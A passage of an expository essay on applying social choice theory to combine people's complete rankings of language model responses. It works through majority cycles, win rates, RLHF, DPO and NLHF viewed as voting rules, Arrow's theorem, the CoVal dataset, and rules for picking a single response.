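# Aggregating people's complete rankings of language model responses

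## The setting: people who each rank every response

People often disagree about which of a large language model's responses to a prompt is best. Developers train these models on human judgments of their responses, but they usually release one model for everybody, so training has to combine conflicting judgments into a single pattern of behavior. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. It grew out of the study of elections, and over the past few years researchers have applied it to language models by treating responses as candidates.

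In the simplest case, every person ranks every candidate response to a prompt from best to worst, without ties. Real feedback is far less complete, but the simple case still matters because missing data cannot explain a problem that arises with complete rankings.

### One prompt, three responses

The example prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" comes from MultiPref, a dataset in which several annotators (people who compare model responses for a project) judged each pair of responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists two responses to it, of 53 and 356 words, on which the annotators disagreed. Response C below is a third response, invented for this example.

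- **A** is short and neutral: it depends on the taste of the person who will wear it.
- **B** is long: a numbered list of factors to weigh before choosing.
- **C** is a single sentence that picks silver.

Now suppose that the population divides as follows. The percentages are also inventions, chosen because they make trouble later.

| Share of people | Ranking, best to worst | A reason someone might have |
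|---|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C | Dislikes being told what to buy, and would rather read less |
| 35% | B, C, A | Wants something to work with, and finds "it depends" useless |
| 25% | C, A, B | Wants the shortest answer |

Nobody here is confused. Each order makes sense on its own terms.

We write y for a response and ≻ᵢ for person i's ranking, so A ≻ᵢ B means that person i ranks A above B. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) gives the textbook conditions for a ranking. It covers every pair of options, has no ties between different options, and is transitive, so anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Grossi defines a profile as a list with one ranking per voter. For a large population, we only need the share of people who hold each ranking, so we can treat the profile as a probability distribution D over rankings. Here D(ABC) = 0.40, D(BCA) = 0.35 and D(CAB)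 = 0.25, and the other three orders have share zero. Keeping only the shares imposes what voting theorists call anonymity, which means that nothing changes if two people swap rankings.

For any two responses y and y′, the profile determines the pairwise share P(y ≻ y′), which is the fraction of people who rank y above y′. The majority margin is that share minus the share who rank y′ above y, m(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y).

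| Pair | Who prefers the first | Share | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40% + 25% | 65% | +0.30 |
| B over C | 40% + 35% | 75% | +0.50 |
| C over A | 35% + 25% | 60% | +0.20 |

For each response, a majority of people prefer one of the others. This pattern is called a majority cycle, and it means that "give people what most of them prefer" does not determine which response to choose here.

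### Policies and win rates

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt. It is usually formalized as a policy π, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response y given a prompt x. For a fixed prompt, the policy is a lottery over responses, and we can drop x from the notation. A model that always gives response A is the lottery with all its probability on A.

To compare two policies, draw a person at random from the population, draw one response from each policy, and check whether that person likes the response from π at least as much as the response from π′. The probability of a yes is the win rate of π against π′:

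Pr[π ≽ π′] = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≽ y′), summed over all pairs y, y′.

People rank individual responses and never have to compare lotteries, which are random choices among responses. If one policy gives A half the time and B half the time, its win rate against a policy that always gives C depends on how many people rank A above C and how many rank B above C. When those shares are 40% and 75%, the win rate is ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.575.

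Against a rival that always gives A, both policies produce the same response half the time, so the calculation needs a convention for ties. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, count a tie as a full success, since a person likes A at least as much as A. The win rate is then ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.35 = 0.675. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, count a tie as half a success, which gives 0.425. The lottery therefore beats A under the first convention and loses to it under the second. The two win rates always differ by half the probability that the policies give the same response. This difference hardly matters for long free text, where exact repeats are rare, but it matters a good deal in an example with three responses.

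From here on, "win rate" follows Cai and Zheng's definition, which counts a tie as a full success. They use it to define robust alignment as a guaranteed minimum win rate against every rival on every prompt. The expected majority margin is the better measure when ties should favor neither side, because a response has margin zero against itself. For example, the half-and-half lottery has an expected margin of ½ × 0 + ½ × (−0.30) = −0.15 against A.

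### What an aggregation rule can produce

A rule that combines this whole population's rankings for the necklace prompt could produce several kinds of result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses most of them. The rule might choose one winning response, put all the responses in a collective order, or give each a numerical score. It might also return a lottery over the responses, or a small set of responses that together reflect what people want.

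Aggregation for a language model must ultimately produce a lottery over responses, because the model assigns them probabilities whether or not anybody wanted randomness. A single winner is the lottery that always gives that response. A collective order or a table of scores is an intermediate step, since somebody still has to choose how to turn it into probabilities. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that good properties of the scores need not carry over to the model trained on them. Sets of responses are the relevant output when the product shows the user several answers to choose from or merges them into one list.

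Whether the lottery should spread its probability is a separate matter. Conitzer and colleagues point out that any one fixed answer to a controversial question will leave out considerations from some side of the debate, which is a reason to vary the answer. On a factual question, variation is bad. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it in half of its answers.

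### How training uses comparisons

*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) shows how to treat the common training methods as voting rules, although none is presented as one. Each method takes the profile of preferences and the lottery ρ that the model followed before this training, and returns a new lottery. In real models, learning that people prefer one response to another also shifts the probability of other responses with a similar meaning. Holliday and colleagues deliberately leave out this important effect so that any strange behavior they find must come from the aggregation itself.

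Two of the three methods below rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and Zermelo had already proposed in 1929. It gives each response a score r(y) and assumes that a random person prefers y to y′ with probability

P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean an even split, a gap of 1 means about 73% to 27%, and a gap of 2 about 88% to 12%.

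Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits such scores and then trains the model to earn high ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors took part, and in the comparison stage a labeler ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. The researchers split each ranking into its 6 to 36 pairs and trained a reward model, a second network that scores any response, to predict which response in a pair the labeler preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to maximize the expected score minus a penalty, β × KL(π‖ρ).

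The penalty keeps the trained model near its starting point. KL(π‖ρ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of π(y) log(π(y)/ρ(y)) over all responses. It is zero when the two lotteries are identical and grows as π moves probability onto responses that are unlikely under ρ. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and because the trained model could otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The best lottery under this objective has π(y) proportional to ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β). When the penalty is weak, a small difference in score can change the odds greatly. If one response scores 1 higher than another, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

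Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best lottery to express the score of a response as β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels. DPO can therefore train directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to its value under the starting model ρ and lowering that of the rejected one. As before, β controls how far the trained model moves from the starting model.

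Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does not use scores. Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer one to the other. For the necklace prompt, it could store 65%, 75% and 60%. Training then becomes a game between two policies, each optimized to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating. A KL penalty of the same form as in RLHF discourages each player from departing from the starting model and makes the equilibrium unique.

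### Disagreement and noise

The discussion so far has assumed that people who rank the responses differently want different things, but many of the methods above were built on another assumption. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, distinguish two views of voting. It can be a search for a compromise among people with different preferences, where it makes no sense to ask who is right, or a way to measure which candidates really are better, where each vote is an imperfect measurement of their quality. RLHF, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, fits the second view because it treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as error around one shared truth.

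It is sometimes sensible to treat disagreement as error. If the prompt is an arithmetic problem, one answer is correct, and an annotator who prefers another has made a mistake. Condorcet studied this case in the eighteenth century, with voters who each order two candidates correctly with some probability above one half. If three independent voters are each right two times in three, their majority is right 20 times in 27, and adding more such voters makes it right more often. Even on matters of taste, some votes are mistakes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, count misread instructions, carelessness and interface faults as annotation errors, which better guidelines and training can reduce. They distinguish these errors from legitimate variation, which training should not remove.

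Agreement rates alone cannot show how much of the disagreement in real data is error. In the InstructGPT project, training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two labelers would agree about 72% of the time if all labelers shared the same preferences and each misreported them one time in six. They would agree just as often if nobody made mistakes but a sixth of labelers held the opposite preference on every pair.

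Zhang and colleagues examined cases where annotators disagreed. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and on 24% of the examples in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset. When the researchers sorted a sample by cause, length came up in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in the responses came up in 14% and 24%. A case could have several causes, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they labeled the same cases independently (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). The percentages are therefore rough, but they would have to be very far off for the disagreement to be mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models score the two responses about as far apart when annotators are divided as when they agree, even after training on every annotator's label.

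Expert evaluators also disagree with one another. In mental health, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces their disagreement to the different frameworks and norms they worked from.

The necklace example shows the same thing arithmetically. Under Bradley–Terry, if 65% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, then about 85% should prefer A to C, but only 40% do. Better fitting will not help, because any model that gives each response one shared score and adds symmetric noise must put the higher-scored response ahead in every pair, so its majority preferences cannot form a cycle. A small sample can show a cycle by chance, but these shares describe the whole population.

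Both views of voting overlook the possibility that an annotator has no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is true of many annotation responses, which people give only because they had to click something. Such a person has no complete ranking to aggregate, and counting the click as a vote gives it the same weight as a firmly held preference. Asking the question again in another form is a partial test, because someone who really likes short answers is more likely to choose them again than someone who clicked at random.

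## What a complete ranking records, and how rankings are collected

A person has a complete ranking only if the list of responses is finite, they have a judgment on every pair, and their judgments never form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The ranking records the order of the responses but not how much better one is than the next. These conditions are harder to defend for a model in everyday use than for three necklace answers on a screen.

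### The list of responses

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) can write about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones for anyone to read. A complete ranking of all possible responses can therefore only mean the order a person would give if someone could ask them to rank every response. In practice, researchers collect rankings of a small set, usually fewer than ten responses.

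If a person's preference between two responses doesn't depend on which others are shown, removing some responses doesn't change how that person orders the rest. But it can change which response wins collectively. For the necklace prompt, A wins if people see only A and B, B wins if they see only B and C, and C wins if they see only C and A. People's opinions are the same in all three cases, so whoever chooses which responses to show determines the winner.

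If the menu is treated as a sample, the reward model or the language model may well extrapolate from it successfully. But that depends on how the model generalizes, and the participants' rankings are not direct evidence of that. This matters most for a guarantee about every rival response, since they have judged only a handful.

### A verdict on every pair

Voting theory assumes that people can compare any two options. This assumption, called completeness, is also one of the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 utility theorem, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*. The theorem gives conditions under which one number per outcome can represent a person's preferences.

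A person can lack a strict preference between two responses because they seem equally good or because the person cannot compare them. Philosophers tell the two cases apart by slightly improving one option. Suppose someone cannot choose between the short necklace answer and the long one, and the developer then corrects a spelling mistake in the short one. If the two had been exactly equal, the person should now prefer the short one. If the person still cannot choose, the two were not equal, and the person cannot compare them. A form that requires a strict order will record a preference in either case.

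Holliday and colleagues define profiles in which a person may prefer either response, call them tied, or express no comparison. When ties and missing comparisons are allowed, the share of people who prefer A to B depends on how it is calculated. This would be the case if, among 100 people, 40 preferred A, 20 preferred B, 20 reported a tie and 20 gave no comparison.

- DPO's objective counts only strict preferences, so A gets 40 out of 60, or 67%.
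- NLHF, as Holliday and colleagues formalize it, counts a tie as half for each side and ignores missing comparisons. A gets 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.
- One version of the Borda score for incomplete rankings splits the missing comparisons evenly as well, which gives A 60 out of 100.

The three figures would be the same if all the rankings were complete and strict. That assumption is convenient, but it warrants caution because it hides a choice that someone has to make with actual data.

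Researchers sometimes complete a partial ranking by making up the missing part. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) uses 162 sets of rankings from political elections with 3 to 11 candidates. Most voters in such elections rank only some of the candidates, so the researchers fill in the rest with uniform random noise. For a voter who lists 3 of 11 candidates, 28 of the 55 pairs are ordered at random. This may be acceptable for testing how voting rules behave, but it would be a poor way to learn what people want from a model.

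### No cycles within one person

The necklace population has a majority cycle, and one person's preferences can form a cycle for much the same reason. Someone might judge responses on neutrality, practical help, and brevity, and choose from each pair the one that does better on at least two of these. On neutrality the order is A, B, C. On practical help it is B, C, A, and on brevity it is C, A, B. This person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It is debatable whether that is a mistake or just the result of having several standards and no fixed way to trade one off against another.

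Someone who must submit a ranking cannot report such a cycle. Four responses form six pairs, so there are 64 ways to pick a preferred response in every pair. Only 24 of them correspond to a ranking, and the other 40 all contain a cycle. Researchers could find out how often people's answers contain a cycle by asking about each pair separately. Rankings are consistent by design, so they are no evidence that people's preferences are consistent.

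### What the order leaves out

A complete ranking doesn't record which responses a person finds acceptable. Two people can both submit the ranking A, B, C even if one finds all three responses acceptable and the other thinks B and C should never appear. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, therefore have each voter report a utility for every candidate and the set of candidates they accept.

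In the necklace profile, moving that extra line can change which responses a majority accepts. If the 40% group accepts only A, the 35% group accepts B and C, and the 25% group accepts only C, then 60% of people accept C, and neither A nor B reaches half. With the same rankings but different lines, the 40% group could accept A and B, the 35% group only B, and the 25% group C and A. Then 75% would accept B, 65% would accept A, and only 25% would accept C. A developer who releases whatever a majority accepts would release C in the first case and A and B in the second.

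Dong and colleagues give a more extreme example. It concerns the proportional veto core, a rule that uses only rankings and lets any group of voters exclude a share of the candidates proportional to the group's size. In the example, almost all voters approve of almost all candidates, yet the rule selects only one candidate, and no voter approves of that candidate.

### From rankings to pairs: InstructGPT

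The InstructGPT researchers split each labeler's ranking of four to nine responses into pairs before they trained the reward model. Ranking is an efficient way to get pairs. Nine responses form 36 pairs, but a person who sorts the responses systematically needs at most 19 comparisons, and the remaining pairs follow by transitivity. At least 17 of the 36 training examples can thus be comparisons that the labeler never made directly, which is questionable unless the labeler's preferences are consistent.

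The pairs from one ranking are also far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from a ranking together during training. Even then, training treated each pair as a separate comparison and didn't use the fact that the same person had, say, put one response above all eight others.

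### CoVal

OpenAI's CoVal is a more recent public collection of rankings, and is better suited to studying how to serve people who disagree. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the original study, for which OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, with four responses to each.

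The prompts in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) are synthetic and based on parts of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, that people could plausibly dispute. *CoVal* reports that a model generated different views of the ideal answer and then wrote responses to match, from which the researchers drew four at random. In OpenAI's earlier account, three responses came from this process and GPT-4o supplied the fourth. In both accounts, the researchers designed the set of responses to divide opinion, which makes it useful for studying disagreement but a poor guide to how much people would disagree about a model's ordinary output.

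For each prompt, a participant did the following in order:

1. Flag any response that is unacceptable, and explain why.
2. Rank the four responses by personal preference, with a reason.
3. Rank them again by what would be best for the world, with another reason.
4. Rate the prompt itself, for example on whether it has a single correct answer.
5. Rate and write criteria for a good response.

Participants rank the responses twice, first by personal preference and then by what is best for the world. The personal ranking records what someone likes, while the world ranking is closer to a judgment that could be wrong. For example, one prompt asks whether people should stop eating beef. Response A weighs several considerations and leaves the decision to the reader, and response B stresses personal freedom. Fourteen people ranked the four responses to this prompt, and six of them changed the order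 in their second ranking. On personal preference, seven put A above B, six put B above A, and one tied them. On what is best for the world, eight put A above B, three put B above A, and three tied them. Changing the question widened A's lead from one person to five. Because the world ranking always came second, some of its answers may simply repeat the first ranking.

CoVal allowed ties, and half of the 14 world rankings for the beef prompt contain at least one. *coval world prefs*, a dataset derived from CoVal, includes 15 world rankings for a prompt about whether outside influences helped bring down the Berlin Wall, and ten of them have ties. Anyone who wants strict rankings from this data has to break the ties themselves.

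A ranking also omits whether a person found each response acceptable, which the flags record. Participants flagged responses as unacceptable in 4,901 of 18,384 assessments, where an assessment is one person's work on one prompt. For the beef prompt, one person flagged all four responses as unacceptable but still ranked them, with B at the top. In a profile of rankings, that first place counts as much as one given with enthusiasm. Another person flagged D, then ranked it second-best for the world, ahead of two responses they had not flagged. This person may have been careless or may have answered the two questions by different standards.

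#### How many rankings there are

The release contains 1,078 prompts, 1,012 participants and 18,384 assessments, or about 17 people per prompt. Holliday and colleagues use CoVal to test how changing one person's ranking affects training methods. Their 1,399 profiles also average about 17 people each.

The 1,078 prompts can yield 1,399 profiles because one prompt can supply two, one of personal rankings and one of world rankings. If every prompt supplied at least one profile, 321 supplied two. However, the release's counts include both kinds of ranking for every assessment, which would make 2,156 profiles, so the 1,399 profiles cover only part of the rankings counted.

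The number of world rankings per prompt in *coval world prefs* ranges from 4 to about 1,010. In a profile of 17 rankings, each person is about 6% of the electorate, so profiles this small are better for testing voting rules than for estimating what a large population wants.

#### How far people agree

Hitzig and colleagues measured agreement between raters in a follow-up study, in which 982 people ranked three responses to each prompt they saw from a set of 140. For any two responses, the researchers took every pair of raters who both had a strict preference and counted how often they preferred the same response. The three responses were an original and two rewrites of it, so agreement about them is not a good measure of agreement about four deliberately different answers.

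The same calculation on the original world rankings gives 84% for the beef prompt and 50%, the level expected by chance, for the Berlin Wall prompt. Two examples are too few to establish a typical figure, but they show that one average for the whole dataset would combine prompts with near-consensus and prompts on which people are evenly split.

OpenAI reports that participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the responses according to the Model Spec. Hitzig and colleagues report that scores based on the participants' written criteria predicted a rater's choice a little over 60% of the time. Neither percentage measures agreement among people, though both are easy to misread that way.

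#### Limits

OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small, self-selected and restricted to people who read English. About 42% of participants were between 25 and 34 years old. In 41% of assessments, the participant was "not at all likely" to ask a chatbot anything similar to the prompt. In 47% of assessments, participants thought that the right answer depends on a person's values or culture, and in 29% they thought that there is a single correct answer. Aggregating preferences makes sense in the first case, but in the second, participants were trying to identify the correct answer.

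### How much of a ranking a voting rule uses

Collecting complete rankings is worth the effort only if a later step uses them. In 1977 Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules into three classes by the information they need.

| Class | What determines the result | For the necklace prompt | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Who wins each majority contest | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | Pick the response that wins the most contests |
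| C2 | The size of each majority margin | +0.30, +0.50, +0.20 | Pick the highest Borda score |
| C3 | Something that the margins do not contain | 40% ABC, 35% BCA, 25% CAB | Pick the response with the most first places |

Each response wins one contest and loses one, and renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the cycle unchanged. A C1 rule that treats all responses alike therefore cannot favor any of them. A C2 rule can also use the margins, which break the symmetry.

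RLHF, DPO and NLHF all learn from pairs. If everyone has a complete ranking and the data cover all pairs equally, these methods take only pairwise shares from the population, so they are no higher than C2. Most people find it easier to compare two long texts than to order nine, and a project can spread the pairs over many people. Pairwise shares also simplify the statistics. *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems* (2026) requires the result of an election to follow from the matrix of pairwise shares alone, so that statistical tests of the result need only that matrix.

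Reducing complete rankings to pairwise shares loses information, and the loss grows quickly with the number of responses. For three responses, a profile consists of six shares, one for each possible ranking. These add up to one, so five numbers describe the profile, but there are only three pairwise shares. The corresponding counts are 23 and 6 for four responses, and 362,879 and 36 for nine. Many different populations must therefore produce identical pairwise data.

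For example, in profile X, all six orders of A, B and C are equally common. In profile Y, half of the people rank them A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A.

| | Profile X | Profile Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring A to B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share preferring B to C | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share preferring C to A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share preferring B to both A and C | 1/3 | 0 |
| Share preferring both A and C to B | 1/3 | 0 |

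No amount of pairwise data can distinguish X from Y, so every C1 or C2 rule has to treat them identically. Yet in X, a third of the people rank B first and another third rank it last. In Y, the people form two opposed camps, and everyone ranks B second.

The difference matters if a product can show two responses at once. Showing A and C gives everyone in Y their favorite, but a third of the people in X would still prefer B. A developer who knows only the pairwise shares cannot tell which will happen.

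This loss happens when a dataset pools people's pairwise answers without recording who gave them. If the dataset records who answered, and the same person compares A with B, B with C, and A with C, then anyone can reconstruct that person's ranking (or discover a cycle). CoVal keeps each participant's full order with an anonymous identifier, so researchers can use it to test rules from all three classes.

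## Majority cycles, Arrow's theorem and rules that pick one response

The majority cycle in the necklace profile is a problem for a developer who wants the model to give one fixed answer. If the model always gives A, 60% of people would rather have C, and if the model always gives B or C, an even larger majority would prefer another answer. Switching to the answer that majority prefers only creates a different dissatisfied majority. Refusing to answer doesn't avoid the problem, because a refusal is also a response that people can rank.

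A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. There is never more than one, since two of them would each have to beat the other. The necklace prompt has none. If no pair is tied, the lack of a Condorcet winner means that there is a cycle, but a cycle can also exist when there is a Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four responses, where three form a cycle and the fourth beats them all. A developer who needs only one response can pick the fourth and ignore the cycle.

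### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem is about rules that take the rankings of a finite group of people over at least three responses and return one collective ranking, in which ties are allowed. Conitzer and colleagues and Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, both list his conditions, which come to five:

1. Unrestricted profiles: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
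2. Transitive collective ranking: the result compares every pair of responses and contains no cycles.
3. Unanimity: if everyone ranks y above y′, the collective ranking does too.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of y and y′ depends only on how each person orders those two.
5. No dictator: there is no person whose every preference becomes the collective preference whatever the others think.

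No rule meets all five conditions, so any rule that meets the first four has a dictator. A rule that uses only the share of people holding each ranking cannot have a dictator, so it fails at least one of the first four.

The standard proof of Arrow's theorem uses decisive groups of people. A group is decisive for y over y′ if the collective ranking puts y above y′ whenever everyone in the group does. Unanimity makes the whole population decisive for every pair. The proof shrinks this group, keeping it decisive, until one person is left.

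The proof first shows that a group able to decide the order of one pair of responses can decide the order of every pair. Suppose the collective ranking puts A above B whenever everyone in the group does and everyone else puts B above A. Now let the group rank the responses A, B, C while everyone else puts B first. The collective ranking puts A above B by assumption and B above C by unanimity, so it puts A above C by transitivity. The people outside the group could have ordered A and C either way, so by independence the group is decisive for A over C, meaning that the collective ranking puts A above C whenever the group does. Repeating the argument with other responses covers every pair.

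The next step shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group, and it uses exactly the necklace profile. Suppose the people who rank B above C are decisive. They consist of the ABC group and the BCA group, and the collective ranking must put B above C. There are two possibilities for A:

- The collective ranking puts A above C. Only the ABC group wants this, so that group got its way against everyone else and is decisive for every pair.
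- The collective ranking does not put A above C. Since B is above C and C is at least level with A, B is above A. Only the BCA group wants this, so that group is decisive.

The argument doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. Any decisive group can be split in this way repeatedly until only one person is left, and that person is the dictator.

### Which condition to give up

If only one labeler ranked the responses to a prompt, the training data for that prompt contain only that person's order, which can come close to a dictatorship. The reward model reduces this effect by pooling what it learns across prompts.

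Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that virtually all standard rules satisfy unanimity. The condition is hard to object to on matters of taste, but on factual prompts a developer might want to overrule a unanimous sample that is wrong.

A language model needs only probabilities, not a transitive collective ranking, but RLHF still produces such a ranking because the reward model's scores always put the responses in some order. Asking for a single winner instead of a full ranking does not help much either, because a similar theorem holds for rules that return only a winner, as Conitzer and colleagues point out. Lotteries are less constrained, and a later section covers them.

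Independence is attractive for language models because the responses being ranked are usually an arbitrary sample. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) lists it, "whenever possible", among the properties that an alignment method should have. But independence conflicts with majority rule even in the necklace example. Suppose a rule picks A. If everyone then moves B to the bottom of their ranking and changes nothing else, C becomes the first choice of 60% of people, so any rule that respects an outright majority must pick C. This violates independence, because nobody has changed their mind about A and C. The same argument works against a rule that picks B (if everyone moves C to the bottom) or C (if everyone moves A to the bottom). According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of the work after Arrow is that a rule can avoid dictators,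 oligarchies and people with vetoes only if independence is weakened.

Qiu asks whether the problem changes when a rule uses only a random sample of people and issues, as a model's training does. If each issue has at least three outcomes and every combination of collective rankings is allowed, no rule satisfies probabilistic versions of unanimity and independence together with a convergence condition. If only some combinations are allowed, such as those a language model can carry out, the impossibility depends on whether the allowed combinations leave a certain cyclic structure on at least one issue.

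#### Single-peaked preferences

The remaining condition is that the rule must handle every profile. If people's rankings share enough structure, majority rule works on its own. The best-known such structure is single-peakedness, which means the responses can be placed on a line so that each person has a favorite point and, on each side of it, likes responses less the further away they are.

Length could be such a line for the necklace prompt, with the one-sentence C at one end, the short A in the middle and the long B at the other end. The 40% who rank A, B, C and the 25% who rank C, A, B fit this line. The other 35% do not, because they rank the long answer first and the shortest one second. If they ranked A second instead, A would beat B with 65% and C with 75%. No other line fits the original profile either, because the middle response of three can't be the last choice of anyone who fits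 the line, and here each response is somebody's last choice.

Majority cycles cannot occur when rankings are single-peaked. If no pair is tied among three responses on the line, the middle one either beats both ends or loses to one of them. If it beats both, there is no cycle. If it loses to one end, everyone in that majority has a favorite on that side, so they also prefer that end to the far one. That end therefore beats both of the others, which also rules out a cycle. Longer cycles are impossible too, since every majority cycle contains a cycle of three, as Liu and colleagues show.

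Real rankings rarely have this structure. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), only 1.3% of the elections are single-peaked, and nearly all of those come from one set of boxing rankings. Most of the elections are collections of rankings from sports, music charts and similar sources. One person with an unusual ranking is enough to stop an election from being single-peaked, and majorities can be free of cycles even when it isn't. The paper also cites a finding that, in two large Irish elections from 2002, more than 95% of voters would have to be removed before the rest were single-peaked. I expect rankings of open-ended text to be no closer to single-peaked, because responses differ in tone, content and format as well as length.

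 Responses could still line up on prompts where people disagree mainly about one thing, such as how cautious the advice should be.

### Five rules for choosing one response

A developer who wants a single answer despite the cycle needs a rule that goes beyond "pick what beats everything else". Five well-known rules give these results for the necklace prompt:

| Rule | What it picks | Necklace prompt | Result |
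|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The response with the most first places | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% | A |
| Instant runoff | The last response left after repeatedly removing the one with the fewest first places and passing its supporters to their next choice | C goes out, its 25% move to A, and A beats B by 65% to 35% | A |
| Copeland | The response with the most majority wins minus losses | One win and one loss each | Three-way tie |
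| Minimax | The response whose worst defeat is smallest | Worst defeats: A 0.20, B 0.30, C 0.50 | A |
| Kemeny | The top of the ranking that agrees best with people's pairwise preferences | A, B, C scores 1.80 | A |

Kemeny's rule scores a ranking by adding up, over every pair of responses, the share of people who order the pair as the ranking does. The order A, B, C scores highest, with 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.80, followed by B, C, A with 1.70. Every order here goes against at least one majority, and A, B, C goes against only the smallest, the 60% who prefer C to A.

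Four of the five rules favor A, but this agreement is partly luck. The Borda rule, the subject of the next section, picks B. Conitzer and colleagues give a cycle among 23 voters for which instant runoff, Borda and a method called ranked pairs each pick a different winner. Whatever the rule, 60% of the necklace population prefers C to A.

The rules also differ when there is a Condorcet winner. Copeland, minimax and Kemeny always pick it. Plurality and instant runoff can miss it, because plurality ignores second choices and instant runoff counts them only after a person's first choice has been eliminated. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) gives an example in which C would beat either A or B head to head, but A has 180 first places, B has 170 and C has only 130. Plurality picks A. Instant runoff eliminates C, and B then beats A by 240 to 230.

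In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner, but instant runoff elected Bob Kiss and plurality would have elected Kurt Wright (Todd and Volić 2026, *BallotRank*). A balanced response that few people rank first but most find acceptable could lose in the same way. How often it would lose depends heavily on the data. Across all the elections in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, instant runoff picks the Condorcet winner 94% of the time when there is one. On rankings of cities, instant runoff picks it 60% of the time and plurality 46%.

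#### Copeland's rule in reward training

Xiao and colleagues show that a small change to the data makes reward training follow Copeland's rule. Several people judge each pair, and the developer replaces their votes with one label for the majority's choice. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one.

For the necklace prompt, the majority labels form a symmetrical cycle, so all three responses get the same score. The best lottery under a KL penalty is then the one the model started with, so training does not change it. In practice the scores would not be exactly equal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that randomness in training would probably leave one response in a symmetrical cycle slightly ahead, and training would then make the model more likely to give that response for no good reason.

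Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF often works this way already, because many datasets have only one label per pair. But one person's label may differ from the majority's preference. If 60% of people prefer C to A, a randomly chosen labeler will report the opposite 40% of the time, so the Condorcet winner in such data may not be the population's.

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design training losses that imitate the Copeland and Kemeny rules. Their Copeland loss levels off as the gap between two scores grows, so a wide win counts for little more than a narrow one. They prove that, for a single pair of responses, the scores that minimize the loss favor the majority's choice. This result cannot extend to every pair in a cycle, because no set of scores can agree with all the majorities in it.

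### Reward scores and random rankings

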